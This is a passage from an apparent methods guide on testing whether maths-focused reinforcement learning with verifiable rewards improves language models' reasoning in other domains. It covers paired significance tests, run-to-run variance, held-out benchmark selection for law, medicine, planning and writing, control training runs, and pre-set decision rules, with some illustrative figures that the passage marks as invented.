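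In a transfer study, the starting model and the trained model answer the same questions, which is an advantage these figures don't reflect. If a test happens to contain many hard questions, both scores fall, but the difference between them changes much less. A paired comparison uses this advantage by focusing on the questions where the two models disagree.

Suppose that the two models give these results on GPQA-Diamond (the numbers are invented):

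| | Trained model right | Trained model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Starting model right** | 70 | 16 |
| **Starting model wrong** | 30 | 82 |

The starting model scores 86 out of 198 (43.4%) and the trained model scores 100 (50.5%), a gain of 7.1 points. Let b be the 30 questions that only the trained model got right and c the 16 that only the starting model got right. Then

gain = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

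The standard error is √(46 − 14²/198) / 198, or 3.4 points, so the 95% interval runs from 0.4 to 13.7 points. Treating the two scores as unrelated would give a standard error of √(3.5² + 3.6²), or 5.0 points, and an interval from −2.7 to 16.9. The same answers therefore show a probable gain only when the comparison is paired.

Pairing also makes repeated runs more valuable. Question difficulty largely cancels out when two similar models find the same questions hard, and much of what remains is variation in the answers, which averaging can reduce. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculated how large a difference two typical models need on HumanEval's 164 questions before it is significant at the 5% level:

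| Method | Difference needed |
|---|---|
| Separate scores, one answer per question | 11 points |
| Separate scores, averaged over many answers | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per question | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many answers | 2–4 points |

Across many benchmarks, Wang found that variation in the answers usually contributed more to the paired error than the choice of questions did. Pairing doesn't make a very small test reliable, however. If RLVR helps on only some kinds of question, a 30-question exam may contain too many or too few of those. Calculating the paired error also requires each model's result on every question, which papers rarely publish.

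### Training runs vary too

All these calculations describe two particular models and don't show whether repeating the training would give the same result. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one model three times with SFT, changing only the random seed, and the scores were 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The 7.7-point range was larger than any effect they had measured from single runs when changing the data or the recipe, and it invalidated five conclusions they had already written down.

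Detecting a 6.3-point difference between two recipes would take an estimated 11 training runs of each, and detecting a 3.2-point difference would take about 40 of each. These estimates are rough because three runs give only a vague idea of how much scores usually vary between runs, and the variation may differ with RLVR. But most transfer studies train each model only once, so a narrow error bar from thousands of test questions supports a claim about that one trained model, and only weakly supports a claim about training on maths in general.

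### Many benchmarks and their average

Testing more benchmarks also makes false positives more likely. If training had no effect and a study tested 16 independent benchmarks at the 5% level, it would have a 56% chance of finding at least one "significant" change and a 33% chance of finding at least one "significant" gain. A simple correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which here raises the threshold from about 2 standard errors to about 3. Real benchmarks overlap in what they measure, so this correction is somewhat too strict. Researchers can instead name one or two main benchmarks before training. Kirouane and Petrocheilos set their targets for RLVR in advance, and so had to report that one improvement, of 9.1 points, was real but smaller than they had required.

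Averaging the benchmarks gives a single result to test, but a small benchmark can then count for too much or too little. In a simple average of AIME, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro scores, one extra correct answer on AIME counts as much as 401 on MMLU-Pro. AIME also adds most of the noise. At scores near 50%, the average has a standard error of 3.3 points, compared with 1.8 for an average of the other two. Pooling all the questions instead gives MMLU-Pro 98% of the weight, so AIME has almost no effect on the result.

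Neither average measures a natural quantity such as "reasoning ability". A 3-point gain in an average could come from a small improvement on every benchmark, or from a 9-point rise on AIME and no change outside maths. A transfer study therefore needs to report the paired gain and its interval for each benchmark, and any average should leave out tests from the training domain.

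## A worked example of putting together a held-out suite

Suppose a team trains Qwen3-8B-Base, an open pretrained model from spring 2025, with RLVR on competition maths and wants to know whether its reasoning has also improved in other domains. Yin and colleagues ran almost the same training, and their model's scores rose from 68.4% to 82.4% on MATH-500, from 32.9% to 87.2% on HumanEval and from 40.9% to 43.4% on GPQA-Diamond. Someone could cite the HumanEval result as evidence of enormous transfer, or the GPQA-Diamond result as evidence of hardly any, so the team picks its benchmarks, comparison runs and decision rules before training starts.

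### Four properties of a benchmark

The team compares benchmarks on four properties.

**Distance from maths** is how different answering the questions is from solving a contest problem. The team reads a sample of questions and counts how many need calculation, rather than judging by subject, because a question about bankruptcy can come down to arithmetic.

The **need for knowledge** limits how much a model can improve on a benchmark. RLVR on maths doesn't teach a model law or medicine, so better reasoning helps only where the model already has the facts. A test that supplies the facts in the prompt avoids this limit.

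**Answer format** can favour either model. The maths-trained model has practised giving boxed numbers, so asking for one gives it an advantage. An unusual layout can make good answers unreadable. The format also determines how often a guess is correct.

**Protection against contamination** comes from questions that are newer than the model, generated on demand or private.

| Benchmark | Distance from contest maths | Knowledge needed | Answer format | Protection against contamination |
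|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | None | Little | Whole number | Newer than the model |
| LiveCodeBench | Short | Programming | Program | Contest dates, but version 6 ends in spring 2025 |
| ZebraLogic | Medium | Almost none | Completed grid | New puzzles on demand |
| GPQA-Diamond | Short in physics, longer in biology | A lot | One of four options | None |
| SuperGPQA | Short in physics, long in history | A lot | One of about ten options | None |
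| MMLU-Pro law and history | Long | A lot | One of up to ten options | None |

The latest problems in LiveCodeBench version 6 are about as old as this model, so the benchmark offers almost no protection against contamination. The team would have to collect newer contest problems itself.

The table also has gaps. All the tests far from maths require a lot of knowledge, are multiple-choice and have been public since 2025 or earlier. No test in the table covers planning or open-ended writing.

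### Law

The best candidate for law is *OpenExempt* (Servantez, Lawsky and colleagues, 2026), which generates US bankruptcy cases. People who file for bankruptcy can keep some of their property, up to legal limits such as $4,450 of a motor vehicle's value. Each prompt includes the relevant statutes and describes a person's possessions and often their past addresses. A program computes the correct answer from rules that legal experts encoded.

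In some tasks, the model must find the smallest total value that creditors could take. This is an optimisation problem because several possessions can fall under the same exemption limits, so a maths-trained model could improve at it without getting better at applying law. In another task, the model only has to identify which exemptions fit each possession. The team uses this task to test distant transfer because it needs almost no calculation.

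Servantez and colleagues left out rules with subjective conditions, such as whether an item is "reasonably necessary", so that every question has a definite answer. The benchmark therefore tests only whether a model can apply clear rules. It may also be too hard for an 8B model. The 27B Gemma-3 scored 0.50 out of 1 on matching in the easiest tier and 0.33 in the hardest, so the team uses the easiest tier.

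Tests closer to a lawyer's work are harder to score. In *LegalScope*, Han, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave 28 models 861 exam questions and 276 prompts based on real Chinese judgments. Models that did well on the exams usually did well on the cases (correlation 0.82). This supports using exams to rank models, but it doesn't show that a gain from maths training would appear on both.

The automatic grader's scores correlated at 0.91 with human scores on exam answers but at only 0.31 on case analyses. The grader, which ran on GPT-5.5, gave one version of GPT-5.5 an average of 92.8 on the cases, while two lawyers gave it 77.9 on a sample of ten. The grader is too unreliable on case analyses to detect a gain of a few points.

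Older legal benchmarks may also have leaked. *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026) tests for contamination in SARA, a set of tax-law problems, and provides a new synthetic test set based on it.

### Medicine

Common medical benchmarks have the same weaknesses as the general exams. MedQA and MedMCQA, for example, are four-option tests drawn from licensing and entrance exams, according to *From Small to Large* (2026).

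*LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) collects new cases every week from online forums where verified doctors answer questions. The model being tested writes free-text advice, and a second model checks it against a list of points specific to the case. On 50 cases, these scores correlated at 0.54 with doctors' scores, compared with 0.26 for a model that gave one overall grade.

An open-book version, in which both of the team's models get the same retrieved medical texts, helps separate reasoning from recalled knowledge. On cases from January 2026, Qwen3-14B scored 8.7% unaided and 15.5% with retrieved texts. An 8B model would probably score even lower, so the team treats this test as exploratory. *LiveClin* (2026) draws on recent case reports and adds new ones twice a year, but it includes images, which a text-only model can't read.

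### Planning

Huan and colleagues' study included ACPBench, a multiple-choice planning test on which the starting model scored below chance. ACPBench-Hard, the test's successor, has 1,040 open-ended questions, and a program checks the answers. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports running it on 11 models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters.

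They found that the scores reflect two separate abilities: working out whether an action is possible and what it changes, and working out which situations a plan could ever reach or must pass through. Larger models and longer reasoning improved scores on questions about single actions but hardly improved them on questions about what is reachable. RLVR can lengthen reasoning, so the team reports the two groups separately.

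ACPBench-Hard is a fixed set, but new planning problems are easy to generate. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, created 360 new tasks and checked every plan with a program. They also made a second version of each task, replacing all the names with random strings so that models couldn't rely on familiar words. DeepSeek-R1 solved 157 tasks with the normal names and 93 with the random ones.

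Those tasks are far too hard for this team to use, since some involve stacking hundreds of blocks and GPT-3.5 solved none. Qwen3-8B also did poorly on *HeroBench* (2025), a planning benchmark set in a virtual world, where it succeeded on 0.0% of tasks, or 3.9% with extended reasoning. The team could use the same method as the block-stacking tasks to generate problems with only three to five blocks.

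### Open-ended writing

A writing test can reveal whether maths training did any damage, even though the team doesn't count writing quality as reasoning. The main difficulty is that scores depend on the judge. When Yin and colleagues replaced the model that judged Arena-Hard, the win rate of their maths-trained 4B model fell from 64.2% to 32.8%. The chat-trained model came first under both judges, so comparisons between models are safer than absolute scores.

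Judges can also be biased toward a machine's style. The judge in *AGC-Bench* (2026) rated GPT-4's stories about half a point higher than human-written ones on a five-point scale, while human readers rated the two almost equally. The team can first test its judge on the 263 text pairs in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), for which human evaluators agreed on the better text.

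Some writing tests add little to a suite that already includes MMLU-Pro. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) reports that Chatbot Arena's creative-writing scores correlate at 0.87 with MMLU-Pro scores. Mazur Creative Writing, which asks for short stories with required elements, correlates at only 0.47, so the team chooses it.

### The chosen suite

| Candidate | Distance from contest maths | Knowledge needed | Answer format | Protection against contamination |
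|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenExempt, matching task | Long | Little, as the prompt includes the law | List of exemptions | New cases on demand |
| LiveMedBench, open-book | Long | Some, even with retrieved texts | Free text, scored by a model | New cases every week |
| ACPBench-Hard | Medium | Little | Open answer, checked by a program | None |
| Small generated planning tasks | Medium | Little | Plan, checked by a program | New tasks with random names |
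| Mazur Creative Writing | Long | Some | Story, scored by a model | No fixed answer to memorise |

The team makes OpenExempt's matching task and newly generated zebra puzzles its two main tests. Both need little outside knowledge, have answers a program can check, and allow as many new questions as the team wants. They differ in that one involves long legal texts and the other a few short clues. Cheng and colleagues also generated new zebra puzzles for their evaluation instead of using the published ones.

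AIME 2026 shows whether the maths training worked at all. The other tests are secondary and help to explain the main results.

### The comparison runs

Comparing only the original and trained models would leave too many explanations open, so the team adds four comparisons.

The first is the starting model with a repaired prompt. The team adds worked examples, tunes the sampling settings on separate questions and uses a scorer that accepts any clear answer. If this model matches the trained one, better prompting can provide everything RLVR added. Repairing the scorer alone may not be enough. Yin and colleagues corrected badly written line breaks in their 8B starting model's programs, but the model's HumanEval score rose only from 31.1% to 32.9%.

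The team also trains a copy on the same maths problems with a format-only reward, which it gives for any boxed answer, right or wrong. This copy shows how much of a gain is possible without information about correctness. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, explain why this is a better control than rewarding wrong answers. They rechecked the "wrong" answers that Shao and colleagues had used for training and removed 16.4% of the data, mostly because the answers were right. Training on the remaining wrong answers did no better than the format-only reward, and scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than training on correct answers.

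The format-only control may get much less effective training than the main model, because once it boxes every answer, all the rewards in a group are equal and it stops learning. If the budget allows, training another copy with coin-toss rewards can show whether continued training matters.

The team runs SFT on the same problems to test whether reinforcement learning is necessary or more maths training is enough. It samples solutions from the starting model and trains on the correct ones, which avoids bringing in a stronger model's knowledge or style. It uses many solutions per problem because Hou and colleagues found that the number of answers mattered.

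Yin and colleagues made a less careful comparison when they used SFT to train their 4B model on ready-made solutions to other maths problems. The model's GPQA-Diamond score fell from 43.4% to 10.1%. Guessing would score 25%, so unreadable or unfinished answers probably caused much of the drop.

Testing the model after SFT can also reveal a gain that comes from formatting. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a starting model scored 13% on MATH-500, largely because it ignored the answer template. SFT raised the score to 55% and RLVR to 65%, so 42 points of the apparent 52-point gain were already present after SFT.

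Finally, for each main test, the team trains one copy of the model on problems from the same domain, using zebra puzzles or bankruptcy cases that aren't in the test. The copies' scores show how much improvement each test can register. If direct practice doesn't raise the score, a flat result after maths training can't be used to judge transfer. These scores are reference points rather than strict maximums, because Cheng and colleagues sometimes got better results by training on all their domains together.

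These invented zebra-puzzle scores show how the comparisons work:

| Model | Puzzles solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Starting model, original prompt | 9 |
| Starting model, repaired prompt | 21 |
| Format-only reward | 24 |
| SFT on the same maths problems | 26 |
| RLVR on maths | 30 |
| RLVR on zebra puzzles | 64 |

The apparent gain from maths training is 21 points. It falls to 9 against the repaired prompt, 6 against the format-only copy and 4 against SFT. Direct practice on puzzles beats the format-only copy by 40 points, so the 6-point gain from maths training is 15% of the gain from direct practice.

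### What to fix in advance

The team writes down these rules before training:

| Decision | Rule |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint | The last one, after the same number of steps in every reinforcement-learning run |
| Training runs | Three with correct rewards and three with format-only rewards |
| Samples | One answer to each of 4,000 new questions on each main test |
| Primary measure | Score with correct rewards minus score with format-only rewards, on the same questions |
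| Smallest gain of interest | 3 points |

The team evaluates the last checkpoint so that it can't pick one that happens to do well on the tests. It runs a small pilot with separate questions to set the token limit and to choose a difficulty at which the starting model scores between about 20% and 60%, which leaves room for the score to rise or fall.

For the secondary tests, the team can borrow a rule from Cheng and colleagues, who sampled 32 answers per question on AIME and four on other sets with fewer than 400 questions. They also cut large sets to 1,000 questions to save computing time. The team keeps its main tests at full size because it needs the precision there.

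The choice of 4,000 questions follows from the 3-point target. If two models disagree on a quarter of the questions, the paired standard error is about 0.8 points. Because there are two main tests, the team uses 97.5% intervals instead of 95% ones, which gives a margin of about ±1.8 points. On GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions, the same rate of disagreement would give a 95% margin of ±7 points, so that test could easily miss a 3-point gain. (OpenExempt gives partial credit, so there the team calculates the error from the score differences on individual cases.)

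The team will claim transfer on a test if the average gain is at least 3 points and the interval excludes zero. If the whole interval lies below 3, the team will report that any transfer is too small to matter. It will treat any other result as inconclusive.

These intervals don't include the variation between training runs, so the team pairs each correct-reward run with a format-only run that has the same random seed, and requires a gain in all three pairs. This requirement protects against a single lucky run, but it would be met by chance one time in eight, so meeting it is not strong evidence by itself.

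### LiveCodeBench rises but ZebraLogic stays flat

Suppose the maths-trained model gains 6 points on recent programming problems and nothing on zebra puzzles. Maths practice may have improved programming but not deduction. The programming gain could also come from finishing more programs within the token limit. The model could also have improved at puzzles without scoring higher, if the scorer can't read its answer grids or the model runs out of tokens while reasoning.

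To check the puzzles, the team raises the token limit and asks for a single fact from each puzzle, such as the number of Eric's house, instead of the full grid. If the maths-trained model now scores higher than the format-only copy, the grid format or the token limit was hiding an improvement. If it doesn't, and direct practice on puzzles produced a large gain, maths training probably didn't help with this kind of deduction.

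For programming, the team uses LiveCodeBench's test output prediction task, in which the model works out a test's expected output without writing a program. A gain on this task would suggest that the model follows procedures better. If the model improves only at writing programs, the team should check how many programs each model left unfinished.

### GPQA improves only in physics

Chance is the first explanation to consider, because each subject has only a few of the 198 questions. Yin and colleagues' 8B model gained 2.5 points on the whole test, equivalent to only five more correct answers. If the gain is real, the model may be calculating better, or it may have learned to substitute the answer options into equations.

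The team can use SuperGPQA to separate these explanations, because it is much larger and marks the questions that need calculation. If scores rise on calculation questions in chemistry and economics as well as physics, but not on conceptual physics questions, the model has become better at calculation. The team then runs the same calculation questions without the answer options, and if the gain disappears, it came from using the options.

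A gain on conceptual physics questions would be more surprising. The team would need to check the RLVR data for physics questions before attributing the gain to transfer.

### Bankruptcy totals improve but matching does not

Here the model gets better at finding the smallest amount that creditors could take, but no better at deciding which exemptions apply. The simplest explanation is that maths training improved its arithmetic or its search for the best combination. Alternatively, the model may apply the law slightly better, but the matching score is too coarse to detect the improvement.

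OpenExempt can supply the correct exemptions in the prompt, so only the calculation remains. If the maths-trained model keeps its full lead, better calculation explains the lead, and the team shouldn't describe it as transfer to legal reasoning. If the lead shrinks, some of it came from choosing exemptions better.

Both models must get the same help in this test, because the help can lower scores. Servantez and colleagues found that four of the six reasoning models they tested did worse on the totals when the prompt included correct answers to earlier steps.

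### Every score rises

A rise on every benchmark looks like the best evidence of general reasoning, but training on something other than maths might produce it too. As with their 4B model, Yin and colleagues found that a copy of Qwen3-8B-Base trained on chat prompts did about as well as the maths-trained one, even on maths:

| Benchmark | Starting model | Maths training | Chat training |
|---|---|---|---|
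| MATH-500 | 68.4 | 82.4 | 81.0 |
| AIME 2024–2026 | 8.5 | 13.5 | 15.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 40.9 | 43.4 | 47.0 |
| HumanEval | 32.9 | 87.2 | 90.2 |
| MBPP | 43.1 | 65.7 | 63.7 |
| Arena-Hard | 45.6 | 69.0 | 85.1 |

The gains outside maths are therefore poor evidence that practising maths problems was what helped.

Next, the team trains its own chat copy and compares it with the maths-trained model on the two main tests. If the maths-trained model scores at least 3 points higher, maths practice probably added something that carries over to puzzles or legal rules. If the two models tie, reinforcement learning may still have improved the model's reasoning, but the team can't attribute any improvement to the maths practice.
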